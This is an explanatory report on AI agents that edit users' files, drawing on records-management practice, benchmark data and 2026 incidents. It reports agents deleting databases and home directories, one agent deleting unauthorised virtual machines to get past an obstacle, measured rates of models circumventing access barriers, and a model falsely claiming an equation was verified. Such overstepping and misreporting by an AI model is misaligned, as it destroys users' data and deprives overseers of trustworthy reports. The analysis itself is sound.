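# Should AI agents that edit users' files be required to keep the originals?

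## What counts as an original when an AI agent edits a file?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as commands that read, write and delete files. People now give agents access to folders on their computers and ask them to sort photographs, rewrite reports, or convert old documents to newer formats. Some of the changes agents make cannot be undone. Archivists and records managers have long faced a version of this problem, and their practice suggests three duties that an agent might have to its user: to keep the original, to log each edit, and to be able to undo it. People often treat these duties as one, and they use "original" to mean several different things.

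### What an agent can do to a file

Claude Cowork, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a fair example of current AI agents that edit files. The user connects folders, and the model, which runs in the cloud, reaches them through an app on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Claude can read, write and permanently delete the files there, and "write" can refer to many kinds of changes.

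Renaming and moving are the mildest changes, since only the file's name or folder differs. However, moving a file to a folder that already has a file with the same name can replace that second file. Overwriting puts new content under the old name. Converting re-encodes a file in another format. The UN Archives glossary gives two definitions of conversion, both from international records standards. The first is a change of format, and the second adds the condition that the record keeps its characteristics. A spreadsheet turned into a PDF meets the first definition but probably not the second, because the formulas are lost.

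Regenerating the file is the editing method a newcomer is least likely to expect. An agent asked to fix a single paragraph may read the whole document and then write all of it out again. The result looks like an edit, but every sentence in it is newly generated and may differ from the sentence it replaced.

Deleting a file on a desktop usually only moves it. Ramendik, Faure and colleagues (2014), who wrote a common specification for trash cans on free desktop systems such as Linux, separate *trashing* a file from *erasing* it. Trashing moves the file into a special folder and records its old location and deletion date in a small companion file, so that the system can put it back. Erasing removes the file from the file system and frees the space. On Windows, a file deleted from the hard disk goes to the Recycle Bin, but a file deleted from a network location is destroyed, as Microsoft's *Delete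 a file* explains.

Deleting a file from a terminal normally skips the trash. On Linux, the `rm` command "unlinks" a file, which means it removes the entry that led to the data, and the system may then reuse the space. The manual page *rm(1)* (Rubin, MacKenzie, Stallman and colleagues, 2026) describes an option, `-f`, that stops the command from ever asking for confirmation. Pawsey's lesson for beginners, *Removing Files and Directories*, covers deletion under the heading "Deleting Is Forever", and Microsoft's *del* page warns that nobody can retrieve a file deleted with the equivalent Windows command. On Linux, at least, recovery is sometimes possible. Red Hat, a Linux company, shows how to read a removed test file back off the drive, but the method requires either knowing beforehand where the file was stored or doing a brute-force search with specialised tools.

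Agents do much of their work through commands and scripts. If an agent tidies a folder with `rm`, the user can't recover the files from the trash, as they could if they had dragged them there themselves, and they may not know this. The trash also doesn't protect against overwriting, because it only keeps deleted files. An old GNU manual describes an option that makes the Linux copy command back up any file it would otherwise overwrite, but someone has to select it.

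### Records, copies and logs

Many files, such as the leftovers of a software installation, deserve no protection, but records do. The Society of American Archivists defines a record as any stored information that serves as "an extension of human memory" or helps to hold people to account. The international standard that the UN Archives follow is narrower and ties records to legal obligations or the conduct of business. The broader definition suits a home computer better because it includes family photographs. Here, a record means a file kept because someone may later rely on the information in it.

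An agent cannot tell from the file type whether a file is a record. The archival scholar Lemieux observed in 2001 that one person's "management information" is another person's "record", and the same is true of the contents of a folder called "misc". Any duty that covers only records will therefore depend on a guess about what the user might need later.

Four things can stand between a user and a lost record, and they differ in what they hold.

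| | What it holds | When it comes into being | Can it bring the file back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved copy | The original, byte for byte | Just before the agent's change | Yes, while the copy lasts |
| Version history | Earlier states of the file, kept by an application or storage service | As people and programs save the file | Usually, for a limited time |
| Backup | Copies of files, often of a whole disk | On a schedule, or when the user remembers | Only as the file stood at the last backup |
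| Edit log | What changed, when, by whom and on whose instruction | With each change | Only if the description is enough to reverse the change |

The official definitions don't require what matters most here, a record of the file's content just before the edit. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a backup as a copy of files and programs made to help recovery. It doesn't say when the copy must be made, so last Sunday's backup qualifies even though it lacks Thursday's work. The closest official term to an edit log is "audit log", which NIST defines as "a chronological record of system activities". A log can meet that definition without containing any of the old content.

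Synchronising files between devices is not a backup either, although people treat it as one. *Understanding iCloud Photos*, a tip on Apple's user forum, warns that Apple's photo service "backs up mistakes as efficiently as it synchronizes pictures".

### Which original?

The Society of American Archivists' dictionary gives several senses of *original*. An original may be the first manifestation of something, or the thing from which people make copies. In diplomatics, the study of the form and authenticity of documents, it is the first complete and effective version of a record. In law, it is the thing itself, or a duplicate that its creator meant to have the same effect. For a signed letter on paper, all of these senses often describe the same sheet.

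They do not coincide for a computer file. The society notes that earlier versions may themselves be distinct originals, as with the drafts of a speech. Xie, an archival scholar, argued in 2011 that every instance of a digital record is a copy, so the traditional concept of an original no longer applies. Under *Rule 1001* of the US Federal Rules of Evidence (2018), by contrast, any printout of electronically stored information is an original if it reflects the information accurately, so one file can have many originals.

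A person whose agent has just overwritten a contract wants back the file as it was this morning, and neither position helps with that. From here on, *the original* therefore means a file exactly as it stood before the agent's first change to it. It need not be the earliest version, the best version or even authentic. "Exactly" means byte for byte, which a computer can check.

This definition settles most cases in which a file has earlier versions. Suppose a user cropped a photograph in 2019, brightened it in 2022 and gave it to an agent today. The original is the cropped, brightened version, and the agent is not responsible for the photograph as the camera took it. If the agent then makes ten changes, the original is the file before the first change. A program that saves a copy before each change, overwriting the previous copy, ends up with only the version from after the ninth change. If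 the user works on the file and hands it back for another task, that version becomes a new original, because otherwise the user's work in between would have no protection.

The original is harder to identify when a file is synced, because the file is stored in several places. According to Apple's *Set up and use iCloud Photos*, an edit or deletion on one device shows up on all of them. Apple keeps the unedited photo in iCloud, so the user can revert an edit at any time, and a deleted photo can be recovered for 30 days. To save space, a phone may hold only a smaller image while the full-size one stays in iCloud. An agent that copies only the smaller image before editing hasn't saved the original. The original of a synced file is the full version that the change will replace, wherever it is stored.

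Restoring the original of a shared file can erase other people's later work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, saved the state of a text file, applied an agent's edit, applied a later edit by someone else to a separate paragraph, and then restored the saved state. This removed both edits in all four versions of the test file. A merge that compared the versions paragraph by paragraph removed only the agent's edit. When the two edits fell on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. The files were small and artificial, and the edits came strictly one after another, so the test doesn't show how often this happens in an office. The original of a shared file is still its state before the agent's first change, even when restoring it would be a mistake.

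### One photograph, three duties

Suppose a user asks an agent to crop a family photograph to the two grandparents and rename it from "IMG_2041" to "Nan and Grandad 1987". The agent discards everything outside the crop, saves the rest under the new name and removes the old file.

Keeping the original requires the agent to copy the whole photograph, before editing, to somewhere the edit cannot reach. Logging the edit requires it to record the date, both names, the position of the crop and the request behind it. Making the edit reversible requires it to leave a way for the user or the agent to restore the full picture to its old folder under its old name.

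An agent could do the second of these perfectly and fail at the others. The log is enough for the renaming because it contains the old name. It is nearly worthless for the crop because it records the exact size of the missing strip but not the image of the cousin who was standing there. A log helps even less with deletion. The GNU manual describes an option for the `rm` command that prints the name of each file before removing it, which gives the user a complete and accurate list of the deleted files but none of their contents.

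Keeping the original without a log causes a different problem, because the photograph still exists but nothing reliable links it to its old name and location. In the trash specification, Ramendik and colleagues forbid software to work out a file's old name from its name in the trash folder, which may be arbitrary. The software must rely on the companion file, and if that is missing, it must present the case as an emergency. A folder of three thousand saved copies with numbers for names would have much the same problem.

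An edit is reversible, as the term is used here, if the user or the agent can restore the prior state in full. Keeping the original and a good log may not be enough. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the prior state in full, whoever restores it already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version. If only the company's IT department can reach the saved copy, an employee acting alone doesn't meet the second condition. If the agent has already sent a cropped picture to the family group chat, the third condition isn't met, even if the user still has the original on disk.

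Undo can also work with neither a saved copy nor a lasting log. Undoing a rename requires only the old name. An editor's undo button may reverse a crop while the program is open, even if no record remains after it closes. A rule requiring a saved copy before every action would therefore be stricter than necessary for a rename, and it still wouldn't be enough to fully reverse sharing the picture in the group chat.

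When the exact prior state can't be restored, a further action, called compensation, may still repair most of the damage. The user might get a smaller, slightly blurred copy of the photograph from a relative who received it years ago through a messaging app. An agent could also offer to "uncrop" the picture by generating the missing strip. If the photograph serves as a record, that is arguably worse than leaving the gap, because the strip might show a cousin the model made up, and someone may later take that cousin to be real.

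### What "required" could mean

A requirement to keep originals could be a law, a technical standard, a rule a developer trains into its models, or a product default. All four exist, and they bind in very different ways.

Evidence Rule 1002 requires an original to prove the content of a writing, recording or photograph, with exceptions. This requirement is narrow. It governs what a party brings to court and does not require software to keep files. According to the official notes, it will seldom apply to ordinary photographs.

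Like other technical standards, the trash specification uses "MUST" in capitals for its requirements. If a program refuses to trash a file after the user has done something that normally trashes it, the program must warn the user and "MUST NOT erase the file without user confirmation". Programmers aren't fined for ignoring this rule, and the standard binds only software whose makers choose to comply. `rm` isn't presented as a trash can, so it doesn't break the rule when it erases a file.

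A training rule works on the model itself. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the behaviour that the company trains its models towards, and one of its examples of a misunderstood task is an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. OpenAI counts deleting a user's files as a side effect, tells its models to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and prefers steps that the assistant can easily reverse by itself. Neither users nor developers can override this instruction. Something like all three duties appears in the same passage, since the precautions it lists before an irreversible step include backing up the prior state and documenting what the model did and how to reverse it. But precautions "may include" these, so they are suggestions. OpenAI also concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. Such training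 makes careful actions more likely but does not prevent careless ones.

A product default can be that lock because it can be built into the software around the model. In Cowork, the user must select "Allow" before Claude permanently deletes any file, and Anthropic promises this approval prompt in every mode, including "Skip all approvals". It makes no equivalent promise for files that Claude overwrites. Anthropic also cautions that when Claude works by clicking on the screen, it does so without the permission checks that apply to its other tools, so the prompt may not appear if Claude empties the trash with the mouse. The prompt also doesn't save a copy of the file, so once the user clicks "Allow", Claude can delete it for good. Anthropic advises users to keep backups of important files, which leaves them with the first of the three duties.

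## How often do agents delete or damage the files they work on?

Agents rarely delete files without being asked, but they damage files quite often. In OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding work, a recent model did something seriously objectionable in about one task in 1,600, and unrequested deletion was only one of the things counted. In a Microsoft test of long editing jobs, the best models of spring 2026 degraded documents by about a quarter on average. Although deletions get most of the attention, damage may be the bigger problem, because people usually notice a missing folder within minutes but may not notice a wrong figure in a ledger for a year.

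### Deleted files

PocketOS is a small company that makes back-office software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that a coding agent had taken nine seconds to delete the live database its customers relied on. Arthur reports in *How Cursor with Claude Opus Deleted a Production Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus, and that it also destroyed the volume-level backups.

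In one case, an agent deleted a storage volume containing a production database, which nobody had asked it to do, while trying to fix a credential mismatch (a key or password that wasn't the one the system expected). The article *Cursor + Claude Just Nuked a Production Database in 9 Seconds* blames the set-up more than the model. The agent had an access token created for managing web domains, but the token also allowed it to delete volumes on Railway, the hosting service, and no step required confirmation. Where backups are stored can matter as much as whether they exist. These were on the same volume as the database, so a single command deleted both.

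The evidence for the loss is Crane's account. The explanation comes from a confession the agent wrote afterwards, which includes the line "you never asked me to delete anything". This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model's explanation after the event may be only a plausible story.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, people began losing their home directories, the folders that hold nearly everything a user saves on a computer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* describes a case from 10 July. The investor Matt Shumer gave Sol, the model's flagship version, a cleanup task on his Mac, using a mode that lets the model start sub-agents to handle parts of a job. A sub-agent reviewing the work ran `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it, on Shumer's home directory. Shumer stopped the process, but most of his files were already gone.

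eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that a user named Kudish had a similar experience. An agent passed a wrong or incomplete path to a sub-agent, which started deleting files from the home directory. Kudish had backups and recovered. The developer Bruno Lemos said that Sol had cleared the tables of a live database, and he posted a screenshot of the model's message that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together. They often begin by emptying the database, which is harmless only on a test copy.

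OpenAI investigated "a handful" of such reports. Many programs put their settings and scratch files in the user's home directory, whose address is stored in a variable called `$HOME`. A programmer may point `$HOME` at a temporary folder before running a job, so that these files are easy to delete afterwards. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), the model tried to do this but deleted the real home directory by mistake. One easy way to make this mistake is to redirect the variable in one terminal session and run the deletion in another, where `$HOME` still points to the real home directory.

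Sottiaux added that this happened most often when users had given the agent full access to the computer, with the sandbox and auto-review both switched off. The sandbox confines the agent's commands to a limited area, and auto-review has a second model check certain commands before they run outside it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI said the deletions were extremely rare but shouldn't happen even in this unprotected mode, and that it promised extra safeguards.

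OpenAI has confirmed the fault behind the July deletions, so there is more evidence for them than the users' word. But only Shumer's own report shows how much he lost. The evidence for Lemos's case is also his own report, along with a screenshot. Sottiaux's explanation doesn't cover that case, because it involves `$HOME`, while Lemos says a test emptied his database.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a case involving OpenAI's own staff. A user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped when the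 user objected.

As at PocketOS, the agent destroyed something to get past an obstacle, not through a mistake in a command. OpenAI has since tested how often its models do milder versions of this (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Each test run began just after the model had met a barrier that it should have respected, such as an "access denied" message. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without its usual safeguards, so these are not rates of harm. They do suggest that the tendency behind the virtual-machine case was common in Sol and is less common in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that Sol overstepped more when its standing instructions stressed persistence.

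Other losses reported in 2026 include the Davidov family's photographs in February, 48,000 files on a Windows computer in September, the edit of a television season in October, and the law professor William Baude's lecture notes in November. The Windows files were deleted through a junction, which looks like an ordinary folder but points to another one. If a program empties a junction as if it were an ordinary folder, it can delete everything in the other folder, which the user may never have mentioned.

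Shumer's screenshot of the `rm -rf` command was a nearly perfect edit log, but he couldn't restore any of his files from it. Kudish recovered because a copy existed somewhere the agent hadn't deleted.

### From incidents to a rate

Incidents show what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody counts the tasks that ended well. To address this, OpenAI simulates deployment before it releases a model. It takes a real task that an employee gave to an earlier coding agent, keeps the conversation up to a certain point, and has the new model write the next turn. Another model simulates the computer and returns a realistic result for each command, so no real files are at risk. A monitor then reads the new model's reasoning and grades its behaviour from 0 to 4.

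The most relevant grade is severity 3, which covers misbehaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's first example is deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Other examples are disabling monitoring systems and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. Severity 4 requires a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI hasn't observed such actions from either Sol or Astra.

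In the July simulation, Sol took severity 3 actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real use by its staff. OpenAI called the absolute rates low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reads the longest bar in OpenAI's chart as 0.00251, or about one task in 400. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz identifies that bar in *GPT-5.6* as the rate of circumventing restrictions. If he is right, Sol's rate of destructive actions was at most about one in 400, since no other bar was longer.

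OpenAI ran 54,218 tasks with both GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and Sol. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, about one per 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73, about one per 740. These counts cover every kind of serious misbehaviour that OpenAI tracks. The four Astra cases that OpenAI describes involved a borrowed credential, a weakened safeguard, a bypassed access control and a helper program with too many permissions. None involved lost files.

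Both OpenAI and Anthropic also run tests that try to provoke destructive actions, and the rates there are much higher.

| What the company measured | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehaviour of any kind in simulated staff tasks (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.135% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 0.063% |
| Destructive actions in adversarial office tasks, without a confirmation policy (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% |
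| | GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% |
| The same tasks, with a confirmation policy (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% |
| Failures in a test of destructive actions (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.8% |

The Anthropic figures come from hugobowne's notes on the company's own report, in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. OpenAI's office tasks used ambiguous instructions, resources that were easy to confuse, and complicated permissions, though every task had a safe solution. The confirmation policy is a set of instructions for when the model should stop and get the user's approval. Destructive actions fell to zero under this policy in all the models OpenAI compared, including two smaller versions of GPT-5.6. In a separate OpenAI test, Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwriting users' changes.

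The simulated rates come closest to an everyday figure, but Sol's rate depends heavily on the sample. In July a single category of misbehaviour reached 0.25%, while in September, with different tasks and more categories, all categories together came to 0.135%. Comparing two models on the same tasks is therefore more trustworthy than relying on either number alone. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for Sol, which complicates even that comparison. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags than Sol.

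A more serious problem is that the monitor judges misbehaviour from the model's reasoning. Mowshowitz objects that this catches a model only when its reasoning looks guilty. OpenAI does count carelessness as misbehaviour, but the monitor may still find nothing to flag in cases like the `$HOME` deletions. There, the model's reasoning presumably contained a harmless plan to remove a temporary folder, and the damage came from a mistake about where the folder was. The loss would also show up only if the simulated computer reproduced that mistake faithfully. The published rates may therefore leave out some of the accidents that users complained about in July.

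The tasks also came from OpenAI's own staff, and the company warns that its results are a poor guide to outside use. Its staff mostly work with code, and programmers tend to use version control, which lets them restore any version they have committed. A person who asks an agent to tidy fifteen years of photographs usually has no such protection.

If we take Astra's rate at face value, someone who gives the agent 20 tasks every working day would see one serious overstep of any kind about every 80 working days. A company with a thousand such employees would see about a dozen a day. Only some of these oversteps would involve files, and only some of those files would be records.

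### Damage that nobody requested

An agent can also finish the job and leave every file in place, but get some of the content wrong. The best evidence on this comes from *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers who built a test called DELEGATE-52.

Laban and colleagues tested how well models edit documents by giving them pairs of edits, the second of which reverses the first. This let them check the result against the original document instead of writing a correct version of each edited one, which is expensive for long and specialised documents. One of their documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model has to split the ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge those files back into one ledger in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the ledger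 it started from.

In symbols, let $s$ be the starting document, $x^{\rightarrow}$ the forward instruction and $x^{\leftarrow}$ the inverse one. The model first produces a changed document $t$ and then a reconstruction $\hat{s}$:

$$t = \mathrm{LLM}(s;\, x^{\rightarrow}), \qquad \hat{s} = \mathrm{LLM}(t;\, x^{\leftarrow})$$

The two steps happen in separate sessions, so the model can't look back at the original during the second. The score is the similarity between $s$ and $\hat{s}$, where 1 means that nothing of substance has changed. The researchers then put the reconstruction through another pair of edits, and so on for ten pairs, or 20 interactions. They compare each result with the first document, so errors accumulate in the score.

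There are 310 of these work environments in 52 professional fields, from accounting and genealogy to crystallography and music notation. The documents are real ones found online, each 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The model also receives several related documents that the task doesn't require, because real folders contain those too.

For each field, the researchers wrote a program that breaks the document into its parts and compares those, because a plain text comparison would be misleading. A recipe with its ingredients in a different order, for example, is still the same recipe. For recipes, the list of ingredients counts for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score a lot, but converting it to 0.2 kilograms has no effect. Writing separate programs was worthwhile because general-purpose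 measures, including asking GPT-5.4 to judge the similarity, captured at most a quarter of the variation in these scores.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table shows five of them, with the average score out of 100 and the share of runs in which at least one pair of edits lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure by 20 |
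|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 69.9 | 60.5 | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The top three models lost an average of about 25 points, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50. The researchers called a model "ready" for a field if it still scored at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 of the 52 fields. Python code was the only field in which most models were ready (17 of 19). The models did worse on ordinary prose such as recipes and fiction.

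In most rounds the good models reproduced the document almost perfectly, but in a few rounds they lost 10 to 30 points or more at once. These large failures account for about 80% of all the degradation, although the averages make it look gradual. Better models had fewer large failures, and had them later. With GPT-5.4, 13.9% of runs had one by the end of the first pair of edits.

A user who checks an agent's first few edits will probably find them excellent and reasonably stop checking, so checking may not protect the files. Early scores were a poor guide to final ones. GPT-5 scored 91.5 after two interactions and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.1, but they ended at 48.3 and 64.1, respectively.

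The kind of damage also changes as models improve. Weaker models do damage mostly by deleting content, and the strongest mostly by introducing errors into the content they keep. Those errors are harder to notice than deletions, because a recipe that has lost four ingredients looks short, while a wrong amount of butter looks fine until someone bakes the recipe.

Asking an agent to reorganise records is riskier than asking it to alter a piece of text, because splitting, merging and classifying were significantly harder than local changes. Scores were also lower on longer documents. GPT-5.4 finished at 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and at 59.9 on documents of 10,000. When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions, its score fell below 60 and was still falling. Removing the irrelevant documents raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

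### Tools and pictures

In the main experiment, the models wrote out the changed files in full. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by six points on average, even though an agent that can search and replace doesn't have to rewrite the other paragraphs. GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3.

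One reason is that the models often didn't use the tools in ways that would have helped. GPT-4.1 ran code for only 10% of its edits and mostly wrote the files out directly. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 used code for 45% and 39% of theirs, and each lost only about three points, while the other two models lost more than eight. Using tools also made the models read two to five times as much text, and models are known to do worse with long inputs. The tasks were chosen to require some understanding of the content, so a short program could not have done them alone. An agent asked to sort a spreadsheet by date can use an ordinary sort command, and nothing in this experiment suggests that it would garble the rows.

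Pictures fared far worse. In a small trial with six visual work environments and nine image-editing models, no model scored above 65 after a single pair of edits, and the best finished at about 30. Scores for images and text may not be strictly comparable, and a score of 30 doesn't mean that 70% of the picture has vanished. But these models generate a new picture for each edit, so faces and backgrounds that the user never mentioned can change too. An agent avoids this problem if it crops a photograph with an ordinary image program, but not if it asks an image model to "remove the man on the left".

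### How far the test can be trusted

Microsoft Research followed the paper with *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and diagnostic tool. DELEGATE-52 does not measure whether the user's task succeeded or whether the user was satisfied. It assumes that people check very little between steps, though many workplaces check a lot, and the tools in the experiment were much simpler than those in commercial products. Microsoft Research also puts the loss for strong models at 19–34%, a range that fits the five best models in the paper, and the average loss for Python at under 1%.

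These are fair points, and the one about checking is probably the most important. Microsoft Research says that commercial systems can reduce the damage with tools built for a particular field and with verification loops, in which software checks the result and sends it back if something is wrong. It gives no figures for how much these help. A verification loop also can't compare the new version of a document with the old one if the agent has overwritten the only copy, so a saved copy helps find damage as well as repair it.

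The test may overestimate the damage from ordinary edits in some ways and underestimate it in others. Each score reflects an edit followed by its exact reversal, which users seldom request, so the loss from one ordinary edit is probably smaller than the table suggests. The edits were also deliberately demanding. Converting a ledger into another format, for example, is much harder than correcting a misspelt name in a letter. But most of the documents were short, and a long contract or a thesis would give the model more to get wrong.

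The paper also covers only models available in spring 2026, and OpenAI alone has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. The final score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. Newer models very likely do better still, so the 25% figure isn't a reliable description of agents in December 2026. But even the best model of the spring had a large failure in more than a third of its runs, so eliminating the problem would take a large further improvement.

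If an agent reorganises a document without saving a copy and the user asks it to put everything back, it has to reconstruct the old version from the new one. The inverse edit in each pair tests this ability, although the researchers weren't studying that situation. GPT-5.4 restored 94.3% of the original on average after one attempt. In this report's terms, that is compensation rather than reversal, and the user can't tell which 5.7% is wrong. The test used separate sessions, so an agent that still has the old text in the same conversation might do better.

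### When the damage comes to light

Recovery depends on someone noticing the loss in time. Shumer saw his files disappearing and stopped the command. The OpenAI employee objected while Sol was still working. Because a deleted file is visibly missing, the user has a reason to check the trash, the version history or last week's backup while a useful copy is still there.

A damaged file is harder to notice than a deleted one because it is still in the right folder under the right name, and its modification date is the day of the edit, as the user would expect. By the time anyone checks the contents, the version history may have expired, and on many systems backups of the damaged file will have replaced backups of the original.

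The DELEGATE-52 figures give a rough idea of how much this delay could matter. Someone might have GPT-5.4 edit a document once a week for 20 weeks, under the conditions of the test, and read it properly only at the end. In the test, 55.2% of runs had at least one large failure by the 20th edit, and 48.2% already had one by the 14th. So in nearly nine out of ten of the spoiled documents, the first large failure would be at least six weeks old when the user found it, and a service that keeps old versions for 30 days would already have discarded the last good one. The weekly schedule is invented, and someone who read the document every week would do much better, though people hand work to an agent partly to avoid that reading.

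Even when the old versions survive, the user has to work out which one to restore. After a deletion it's the last version, but after silent damage it's the last one before the error, and the user may not be able to tell when the error happened. Later versions may also contain good work by other people, which restoring the whole file would remove, as happened in the shared files that Waghmare and Sufi tested.

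The agent's own report is of limited use in finding the error. The agent can accurately report that it split the ledger by type of expense and merged it again, but omit the two payments that changed on the way because it didn't know about them. Sometimes the report is false. In another case from inside OpenAI, Sol updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, knowing this was false. The falsehood was discovered only when someone challenged the claim and Sol found that the script had been given the expected answer.

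## What do archivists and records managers require?

Records managers don't rely on an editor's own account of an edit, whether the editor is a clerk or a program. For the records that matter most, they require something close to all three duties: the earlier content must be kept, a log must show who changed it and when, and someone must be able to restore the old version. But they require this only for certain records and for a fixed period, after which they usually require the records to be destroyed. They also wrote these rules for government offices, drug companies and stockbrokers, so the rules need some changes to fit a family's photographs.

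### Four qualities of a record

The main international standard for records management is ISO 15489-1 (ISO, 2016). It covers records of any structure or form and calls for controls that preserve their authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability. The Australian edition, *AS ISO 15489.1:2017* (Standards Australia, 2017), lists these four qualities as the characteristics of "authoritative records", which are roughly the records that someone can safely use as evidence.

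Suppose the secretary of a residents' association asks an agent to tidy up the minutes of its March meeting. The minutes are authentic if they are what they purport to be, which means that the named person wrote them at the stated time. If the agent rewrites them in December and leaves the secretary's name and the March date at the top, they are no longer authentic. This is easy to fix by adding a line that states who revised the text, when and at whose request.

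A record is reliable if people can trust it as a full and accurate account of what happened. This normally requires someone with direct knowledge to write it at the time or soon afterwards. An agent editing the minutes wasn't at the meeting. It can safely correct the spelling of "drainage", but if it changes "two residents objected to the fee" to "residents discussed the fee", the minutes become less reliable because they no longer record the objections, even though they read more smoothly.

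A record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered. An organisation may still authorise corrections, but people must be able to identify and trace each one afterwards. If an agent regenerates the whole document, a reader can't find the differences unless the earlier text survives.

Usability means that people can find the record, open it and understand it. Agents can help a lot with this, for example by renaming "doc3_final2" or converting minutes from a word processor that disappeared in the 1990s. But making a record usable often means changing a file that should be left alone to preserve its integrity. Digital archives deal with this conflict by keeping both the original and the changed version.

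### The received file and the working copy

Most digital archives organise their work around the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), a reference model that space agencies drew up because they had decades of satellite data to look after. In this model, a depositor sends the archive a submission package. The archive turns it into an archival package, which holds the files and whatever people will later need to understand and check them. Readers get a dissemination package made from the archival one, so if they damage a file, the archive's version is unaffected.

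An archive that receives a disk of old word-processor files typically begins by computing a checksum for each file, a short string that will almost certainly change if even one bit of the file does. It then stores the originals where staff can't casually edit them. If a format is going out of use, staff convert a copy and keep it with the original. They recompute the checksums from time to time to check whether any file has changed.

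OAIS itself is less strict and allows an archive to replace a package with a converted version. Many archives keep the received file anyway, because conversion errors can go unnoticed for years and a better converter may come along later.

Archives also log each step, often using PREMIS, a data dictionary that the Library of Congress maintains. A PREMIS log links a file to the events that affect it, such as conversion, renaming or deletion, and links each event to the "agent" responsible, which can be a person, an organisation or software. An AI agent's edit would fit this scheme fairly easily. The entry would give the date and outcome of the change, link to the versions of the file before and after, and name both the model and the person who instructed the model.

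Software on a home computer could follow the same routine by copying a folder to a place the agent can't write to, taking checksums, and then letting the agent work on the version left in place. The routine suits finished files better than files still in use. An archive's holdings hardly change from year to year, while a user may be typing in the same folder that the agent is reorganising.

### Rules for drug makers and stockbrokers

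The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depends on records that drug companies keep about themselves, such as the test results for each batch, so it needs to know whether anyone has altered them. eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), the FDA rule also known as 21 CFR Part 11, requires in section 11.10(e) "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" that independently record when an operator creates, modifies or deletes a record. Under the same section, "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." Companies must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record, and the FDA may inspect and copy it. As of 6 August 2026, the code showed no amendment to the section since 1997.

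The clause about obscuring carries over a practice from paper records. A scientist who writes a wrong figure in a laboratory notebook strikes it out with a single line so that the next reader can still see it. Buta, on the blog of ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, calls the clause one of the most under-implemented in the industry, because many teams log who changed what and when in their electronic records and consider that enough. Such a log can leave out the old figure.

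For AI agents, the important word in the FDA's standard is probably "independently". A log that an agent writes about its own edits is not independent, and Sol's false claim to have verified an equation shows how wrong such a log can be. To meet the standard, the software that carries out the agent's commands would have to write the log without relying on the model's reports.

The FDA Group, a consultancy, quotes the FDA's view that audit trails should generally cover actions "important enough to memorialize in the electronic record itself", which would presumably leave out an agent's temporary files and the documents it only reads. For laboratory studies, FDAnews' *Audit Trails Remain Critical Defense During FDA Inspection* quotes a further rule that each change to an automated entry must come with a reason. An agent can usually give the user's request as the reason.

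Other FDA rules are much looser. Part 11 doesn't apply to the records that food manufacturers keep under Part 117, a food safety rule. eCFR's *General requirements applying to records* allows these records to be originals, photocopies, scans or other accurate reproductions.

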